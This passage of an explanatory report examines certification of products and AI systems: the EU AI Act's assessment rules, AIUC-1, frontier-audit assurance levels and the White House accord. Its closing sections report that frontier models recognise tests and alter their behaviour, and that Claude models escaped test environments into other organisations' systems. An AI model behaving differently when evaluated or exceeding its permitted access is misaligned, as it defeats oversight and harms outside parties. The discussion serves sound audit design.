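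Those courts disagreed. Informa Pharma Intelligence's *European Court Weighs In On TÜV Rheinland PIP Case* (2017) describes TÜV Rheinland's experience in national courts up to then as a "nightmare". But in June 2017, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim. In 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland was negligent. A notified body's financial risk from a careless audit therefore depended partly on where the patient sued.

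### Visits without warning

In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers of medical devices unannounced. The regulation that replaced the directive in 2017 made such visits compulsory at least once every five years and required inspectors to test a sample of devices. A manufacturer can no longer count on having time to hide the wrong silicone before an inspection, though a fraud that began just after one visit could still last for years.

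The EU is still reforming the notified bodies 16 years after the discovery at PIP. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) sets uniform rules for how they manage quality and assess medical devices. But the cost of the closer checks that legislators demanded after the PIP scandal has also led to pressure to relax them, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the medical device rules to reduce the burden on companies.

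### Which AI systems need an outside examiner

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends CE marking to "high-risk" AI systems. Some are products that already need the mark, or safety components of those products, such as software that controls a medical device. Others are for sensitive uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring. The following table is drawn from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which gives the text as amended in July 2026.

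| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Longest certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | Four years, if a notified body issues one |
| Biometrics otherwise | A notified body | Four years |
| Other listed uses, from infrastructure and education to policing and elections | The provider | No certificate |
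| AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires | Five years, if a notified body issues one |

Biometric systems include those that recognise faces at a distance or infer emotions from someone's body. If the police or immigration authorities are going to use such a system, a public authority takes the place of the notified body.

The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. A provider that assesses its own system must check that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that its technical documentation shows the AI system meets them too, and that its development process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, takes legal responsibility for it and applies the CE mark.

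A notified body also starts with the quality system and the documentation, but it can demand more tests and, where necessary, get full access to the training and test data. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run its own. It can examine the trained model itself only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. An examiner who suspects that a system doesn't behave as documented may therefore have to go through a lot of paperwork before being allowed to examine the model.

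The Act makes it harder to shop around for a lenient certifier. A provider must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body. Each notified body must tell the others about certificates it refuses or withdraws, which TRUSTe's competitors did not have to do. The Commission can also investigate a notified body and remove its designation if the member state does not act.

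For some high-risk systems, the Commission will choose the notified body that does the testing. Its AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment the Act requires when a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, or when a high-risk system is part of a very large online platform. It must delegate the tests to notified bodies and can dismiss them immediately for poor work. As in the Gujarat system, the provider doesn't choose its auditor, but unlike in Gujarat, it still pays the auditor directly. In practice, this will mainly affect biometric systems, since few other systems under the AI Office need an outside assessment.

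The mark partly shows which assessment route a provider took. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number must follow the letters CE. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system marked only with those letters can tell that nobody outside the provider had to approve it before sale. Few buyers are likely to know this, and many may assume that a public authority tested the system.

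The CE mark applies only to high-risk systems, so general-purpose models don't get it, and the Act imposes separate duties on their developers. A CE mark on a recruitment tool built on a large language model would be evidence about the tool. A company that uses the same model to write software would have no CE mark to consult.

### When the system changes

Developers replace AI models far more often than every four years, so the rules on changes matter more than the expiry date. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

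Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and replaces the language model inside it. If the new model treats older applicants differently and the company had not planned for the change, the tool needs a new assessment. If the company had described in advance the change, its effects on performance, and the measures to keep the tool compliant, the tool may not need one. This exception is sensible for systems that keep learning after sale, because constant reassessment would be impossible, but it gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can.

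When a notified body assesses a system, the provider must report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change requires a new assessment. A provider that assesses its own system makes that decision itself. It must keep its declaration up to date, but it has no certificate that expires after four years, so no outsider has to examine the system then.

### Checks after the sale

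Most providers of listed systems will assess themselves, so much depends on what happens after they start selling. Before selling, they must register the system in an EU database. Much of the database will be public, but entries for policing, migration and border control will be in a restricted section, and systems for critical infrastructure will be registered nationally. A provider that decides its system is not high-risk, even though its use is on the list, must also register it, so that authorities can find companies that have exempted themselves.

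The provider must then collect data on how the system performs and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

National market surveillance authorities can demand a system's documentation and the data used to train and test it. They can also get the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have not been enough. They can suspend sales or order a system off the market.

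The Act requires notified bodies to carry out "periodic audits" but does not mention unannounced ones. But general EU law already lets market surveillance authorities inspect companies without warning and buy products under a false identity, and the AI Act allows them to use these powers remotely. For example, an official could open an ordinary customer account with a recruitment service and submit invented applications. The provider could not prepare for the test, and the system would be less likely to detect it.

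### Rules that do not apply yet

No AI system yet needs a CE mark under the AI Act. The Act's high-risk rules were to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to regulated products from August 2027. Shortly before the first deadline, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

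One reason was that the harmonised standards were late. European standards organisations write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act they cover. Without them, a provider has to work out for itself what level of accuracy is appropriate for a system that screens job applicants. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the postponement is partly meant to give companies the standards and guidelines before the rules apply.

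The delay matters most for biometrics. Providers may assess their own biometric systems only if they have fully applied official standards, so until such standards exist, they all need a notified body.

Notified bodies may also be scarce. The European Parliament and Council blame the postponement partly on delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. The codes that define which kinds of AI a notified body may assess became law only in July 2026, and the European Commission has planned guidelines on how notified bodies qualify. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may assess the AI in them under certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

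For several years after the rules take effect, a missing CE mark won't show that a system is illegal. If a provider sells even one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without the mark until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A buyer who comes across a recruitment tool without a CE mark in 2029 will have to find out whether it breaks the law or predates the deadline. The exemption also gives companies a reason to leave an old design unchanged, even where a change would make it safer.

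### Whether providers should assess their own systems

Legislators relied on self-assessment because certifiers had too little experience with AI. The European Commission's *Recital 125* limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers know product safety, whereas many AI systems pose different kinds of risk. An examiner who checks lift brakes may not know how to judge whether a credit-scoring system discriminates.

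Requiring outside assessment before there are enough assessors could also block the market. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2,000 systems need certificates and 20 notified bodies can each assess 25 a year. The first round would take four years, by which time the earliest certificates would be expiring and renewals would take up all the capacity. New systems would have to wait, including some safer than those already on sale. Large companies could bear the delay and fees more easily than start-ups.

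PIP had an outside assessor, TÜV Rheinland, so the case is not a strong argument against self-assessment either. TÜV Rheinland's announced visits did not stop the deception, and a company prepared to deceive its auditor would certainly have signed a false declaration.

The stronger objection is that honest companies can miss their own mistakes. A developer that overlooked a flaw while building a system may well overlook it again while assessing it. An outsider might catch it, even without any power to uncover fraud. The harm is also harder to notice than a ruptured implant. A rejected job applicant rarely knows what the software did with other people's applications, so a faulty system may produce no complaints for years.

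Self-assessment also needs a credible threat of inspection. Suppose it would cost €200,000 to make a recruitment tool comply, and authorities examine one such tool in fifty. A developer who cared only about money would comply only if being caught cost at least €10 million. The Act's maximum fine for most breaches of the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €10 million would therefore pay at most €300,000, and fines alone would not deter a developer that small unless authorities inspected most of the systems on sale. This calculation exaggerates the temptation to break the rules, because the company might also lose the right to sell the tool, and most companies have other reasons to obey the law.

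The energy label also relies on suppliers' own declarations, and non-compliance with it seems to have been a real but limited problem. But electricity use is much easier to measure than discrimination, so the AI Act may do worse.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses without a new law. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Neither is known, because the rules don't apply yet. Random retests would show how well self-assessment works, but authorities that investigate only after complaints will learn little about faults that nobody notices.

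Counting CE marks would not show whether assessments were lax, because every AI system sold legally would have one either way. Saturation does not harm a compulsory mark, since it was never meant to distinguish one legal product from another. Decoupling does, because it defeats the mark's purpose of keeping unsafe products off the market. If the law admitted every system that passed the lax test in the example of the thousand AI systems, buyers who assumed that any system on sale was safe would get an unsafe one more than half the time.

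## Audits of AI systems designed to stay informative

The EU's rules for high-risk AI will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, buyers mostly have to rely on private certificates and voluntary audits. Some of the newer schemes include safeguards that TRUSTe and SOC 2 lacked. These newer schemes differ in what they examine and in how long a result stays valid.

### AIUC-1, with a new test every quarter

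In 2025 a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, such as refunding a customer or updating a database. AIUC-1 covers the agent a company sells, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers how the company manages AI. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six areas, from security and reliability to effects on society. They address risks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read.

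The vendor decides which agent to submit. An auditor then collects evidence about the vendor's controls and writes the report, while AIUC tests the agent. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, from a company that sells customer-service agents, puts the process at roughly four to ten weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, but the agent has to undergo technical tests at least every three months to keep it, whereas ISO auditors return once a year.

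It is unclear how many agents hold the AIUC-1 certificate. Holders still advertise being the first in their trade. In May 2026 Fieldguide (2026) announced that it was the first AI platform for audit and advisory work to earn the certificate. In November BlackLine called itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn it (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Once a trade has a certificate holder, later applicants will have to define a narrower trade or find another reason to pay for certification.

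### Who profits from an AIUC-1 certificate

Zeltser's first concern is that AIUC does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools and data the audit covers. A vendor that sells ten agents could certify only the safest one. The vendor also chooses its auditor, as companies do for SOC 2. For some safety and society controls, documents alone can be enough evidence.

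The vendor cannot shop around for a lenient tester, because AIUC does the technical testing. But AIUC also wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. It therefore gains from having more certificates issued and also decides who may audit for them. Zeltser compares this with credit-rating agencies, which charged the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

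AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because claims against certified agents would cost them money. The reasoning is sound, but the strength of the incentive depends on how much AIUC would lose. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by the AI security company Mindgard, points out that a partner insurer carries the policies and AIUC earns a commission, part of which depends on results.

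Suppose that certifying an unsafe agent raises the chance of a $1 million claim by ten percentage points. An insurer that would pay the claim itself should give up as much as $100,000 in fees to avoid certifying that agent, while a certifier that would lose only a $30,000 commission should give up no more than $3,000. AIUC may have more at stake, but a buyer can't judge that without knowing the terms. Insurance also doesn't give anyone a reason to prevent harm that never leads to a claim.

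In October 2026 AIUC announced a joint offering with the AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly tests. Journal of Accountancy reports that it is still a pilot and should launch fully in early 2027.

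Adding AIUC-1 does not fix the weaknesses in SOC 2 that the Delve allegations exposed, and buyers who never read their suppliers' SOC 2 reports may not read AIUC-1 reports either.

### Audits that state how much the auditor could check

Harbaugh and colleagues showed that buyers discount a label when they do not know how strict it is. One remedy is to publish how strict the label is along with the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for frontier developers, whose systems are at most a year behind the best available. Each audit would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

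| Level | What the auditor does | Current status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses particular systems | The best current practice, proposed as a baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
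| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust and examines the full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The evidence could include the inner workings of a model, records of how the company trained it and used its computing power, minutes of decisions, and interviews with staff. The auditor would need more of this evidence for higher levels. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

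The audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a model can do harm without reaching a customer. Auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

No audit feasible today can rule out deception. At AAL-1, an AI developer could mislead its auditor much as the breast implant manufacturer PIP misled its own. Readers who know the scale will allow for this, but others might mistake level 1 for the top grade, as shoppers could with an A+ on a fridge.

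Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically if one of them fails. They warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks" as a developer adjusts a model or the software around it. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, look again after a new release or serious incident, and use software to monitor the rest. Short-lived web certificates solve a similar problem, but they expire on a fixed date whether or not anything has changed.

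Most of the marks described so far became less informative, or at least no more informative, as they spread. Brundage and colleagues expect AI audits to become more informative if auditors do the work well. Auditing at scale would show auditors which safeguards had failed in practice, and they could use this to improve the standards. This is plausible, because an auditor who has examined 50 developers knows more about what usually goes wrong than one who is examining their first.

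The benefit depends on auditors sharing what they learn, and rapid growth could use up the supply of competent auditors first. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this danger, warning that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". Their main safeguard is a non-profit body that would inspect auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Journal of Accountancy reports that the board's 2025 inspections found significantly fewer audits with too little evidence to support the auditor's opinion than its 2024 inspections did. One year's change does not show that the inspections caused the improvement, but nobody could have noticed it without an inspector counting failures.

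The proposal leaves open who should pay for audits, but it calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, an arrangement that did much damage in Gujarat. It also includes standard terms to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Nearly 50 people contributed to the paper, including two from AIUC and several from other organisations that assess AI. These organisations would gain from more demand for audits, although contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim.

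### Certifying what happens in use

The Digital Trust Council wants certifiers to judge an AI system by how it affects people once it is in use. Papakonstantinou and colleagues distinguish a system's outputs, such as its benchmark scores, from its outcomes, which are its effects on people and institutions over time. A system can have good outputs but poor outcomes. For example, a hospital tool might accurately rank patients by urgency in tests but raise so many alarms on the ward that nurses start to ignore it.

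Their certificate would also require evidence of benefit. They argue that companies do no more than the law requires because nobody rewards them for doing better. In high-stakes settings, a developer would have to show that its system does enough good to justify the risk of using it.

Outcome certification would directly assess a model's behaviour, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not. It would also be hard to pass by performing well only for an examiner, since the evidence comes from ordinary use. But certifiers could collect that evidence only after people had been exposed to the system, and they would need a lot of it to rule out rare harms.

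If a system handles n cases without a serious failure, the certifier can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one case in 10,000 ends in serious harm, the certifier needs about 30,000 cases without serious harm. A system that handles 100 cases a day would take 300 days to reach that number. The developer may well have replaced the model by then, which restarts the count.

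Someone also has to notice the failures. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that the United States has no standard, compulsory way to report AI failures, whereas airlines must report accidents and regulators monitor the side effects of medicines after they go on sale. Outcomes also depend on the user. The hospital tool might work well on a ward with enough nurses and badly on an understaffed one, so a truthful certificate would have to name the setting. A vendor with customers in many settings would then need many certificates or one with very cautious wording.

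### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (which some reports list as SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other people's systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and oversees the fixes.

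None of this is law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the White House published some after a meeting with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene the board committee. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadline for hiring them is also a month before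 the standards are due, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing what it will have to check.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep their promise with audits of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls. The other might agree to a scope so narrow that the auditor never examined the main risks, and customers could still mistake the favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

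Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, wants minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and outside checks on auditors' work, at a cost that smaller developers can afford. Schellman sells audits of this kind and was the first firm authorised to audit for AIUC-1, and strict qualifications would favour established firms like it over new competitors. The objection is still correct, because the accord's promise of an "independent" auditor means little until someone says what would disqualify one.

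If all six companies meet the deadline, customers will not be able to tell them apart by whether they have an auditor. They would have to compare the findings, which under the accord go to each company's own board. Boards can do more than customers to correct a fault, so the audits may be useful even if they remain private, but people outside the company would not learn from them how safe its models are.

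### Bills on third-party assessment

Legislators could supply the definitions that the accord lacks. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals for outside assessment. One federal example is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which its sponsors circulated as a discussion draft in June 2026. It groups independent verification with transparency and whistleblower protection, which belong together because an employee may know about evidence that the company kept from its auditor.

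A statute could make audits compulsory, set qualifications for auditors and require companies to publish the results, but it could not make the tests accurate. CDT stresses that it is hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend, and notes that experts disagree about which risks matter most. SOC 2 shows what can happen when demand for a report exceeds the supply of careful examiners. If a law required every developer to have an audit before good tests existed, many would buy whatever audit was available.

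### Certificates that buyers cannot compare

A company that wants to reassure its customers about AI can already choose between several marks, and others are on the way.

| Scheme | What the examiner looks at | When the next check is due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI | Every year, with renewal after three | In use |
| AIUC-1 | One agent and the controls around it | Tests every quarter and an audit every year | In use |
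| AIUC-1 with SOC 2 | The same, plus the company's data security | Tests every quarter | Pilot |
| White House accord | Whether a developer's safety controls work | No schedule | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
| Assurance levels | A developer's systems and practices as a whole | After a release, an incident or a failed assumption | Proposed |
| Outcome certificate | A system's effects in use | Continuing evidence from use | Proposed |

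These schemes can't be meaningfully ranked because they assess different things. A buyer who sees different badges on two suppliers' websites can't tell which supplier is safer. In the survey of venture investors that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, only 27% felt their firm had any expertise in responsible AI, and most small businesses probably have less. Harbaugh and colleagues expect labels to lose value as schemes multiply under these conditions, which also give vendors little reason to choose a tough scheme.

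The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has added AIUC-1 to its STAR registry, where companies display their security credentials. In the announcement, AIUC's standards lead, Emil Bender Lassen, predicts that this will reduce complexity. A registry makes it easier to confirm that a certificate is genuine, but it would help buyers more if it also recorded how many applicants had failed.

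AIUC-1's auditors now compete with one another. Schellman was the first, and in November 2026 the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced that it too had full accreditation. The British Standards Institution also sells the certification. More auditors can serve more vendors, but vendors also have more alternatives if an auditor asks awkward questions. Fieldguide, whose own agents hold the certificate, sells software that supports AIUC-1 audits. Selling such software is not improper in itself, though Delve's customers also got their reports through software that made audits faster.

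Sellers already claim more for AIUC-1 than its tests can support. BSI tells companies on its sales page, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, that the certificate helps them show that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for real use. In Fieldguide's press release, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said that auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". Zeltser more cautiously advises buyers to treat an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that someone tested controls specific to agents. They should then find out which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, and ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

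### When the model changes after the audit

A fridge with a B energy rating will use about the same amount of electricity next year, but an AI agent may run on a different model by then. The vendor may also have connected it to new tools or rewritten its instructions. If the vendor rents the model from another company, that company may change the model too.

In the example of the thousand AI systems, the strict test produced 390 certificates, 360 of them for safe systems. If every developer updated its system once a month, and each update had a 3% chance of making a safe system unsafe, only 250 of the 390 certified systems would still be safe after a year. The share would have fallen from 92% to 64%, although the certifier had made no new mistakes and issued no new certificates. The percentages would be the same if it had issued only a few certificates.

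Quarterly tests would limit the damage. After three months, 329 of the 390 certified systems (84%) would still be safe. A second test with the same accuracy would catch 58 of the 61 unsafe ones, if systems wrongly passed the first time were no more likely than other unsafe systems to pass again. It would also fail 33 safe systems, whose developers would have to appeal or retake it. A certifier that tests often therefore needs a test that rarely fails safe systems, or honest developers will prefer a scheme with fewer tests.

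Tying the certificate to one exact version would remove the uncertainty, but the certificate would lapse with every trivial update. Under Brundage and colleagues' compromise, somebody has to decide which changes undermine a finding's assumptions. If the developer decides, it has a reason to call most changes minor.

### When the model recognises the test

Retesting cannot correct a test that the system recognises. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that frontier systems are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. They add that METR, an independent AI evaluator, no longer considers pre-release tests a sufficient safeguard on their own. A model may adjust its behaviour without any plan to deceive, because it may have learned in training that certain kinds of task are graded and that careful behaviour earns a better grade.

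Suppose that one in five of the 600 unsafe systems recognises the strict test and behaves well during it. Those 120 systems would pass as often as safe ones do and receive 108 false certificates, while the other 480 would receive 24. Of the 492 certificate holders, 73% would be safe, compared with 92% if no system recognised the test. The number of certificates again makes no difference, since a certificate would be just as unreliable if only 50 typical systems had applied.

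Repeating the test would hardly help, because the systems that recognised it the first time would recognise it again. A second round would raise the share of certificate holders that are safe from 73% to 77%. If no system could recognise the test, a second round would raise that share from 92% to more than 99%. An independent laboratory that retested a few holders would have the same problem, and might take a high pass rate as proof that the certifier was strict.

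Models can also treat a real environment as a test. Mascellino notes that Anthropic reported four cases in 2026 in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. By Anthropic's account, the models had been told they were in a simulation and gave too little weight to signs that their surroundings were real. If a model is less careful when its actions appear to have no real consequences, an obvious test may make it look more dangerous than it would be in use, so such tests could fail some safe systems as well as pass unsafe ones.

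Certifiers can make tests harder to recognise by using real, unedited tasks from customers or by posing as customers, as EU authorities are allowed to do. They can't do this for the most dangerous behaviour, because it would be unethical to ask an agent to attack a real hospital to see whether it refuses. In such cases, an auditor with access to the model's inner workings might look for signs that it has recognised the test. Brundage and colleagues want developers to grant this kind of access, among other things. Auditors can also compare an agent's behaviour during testing with logs of its work for customers in the same month. A large difference would be a reason to suspend the certificate, but auditors could find it only if customers agreed to let someone read the logs.
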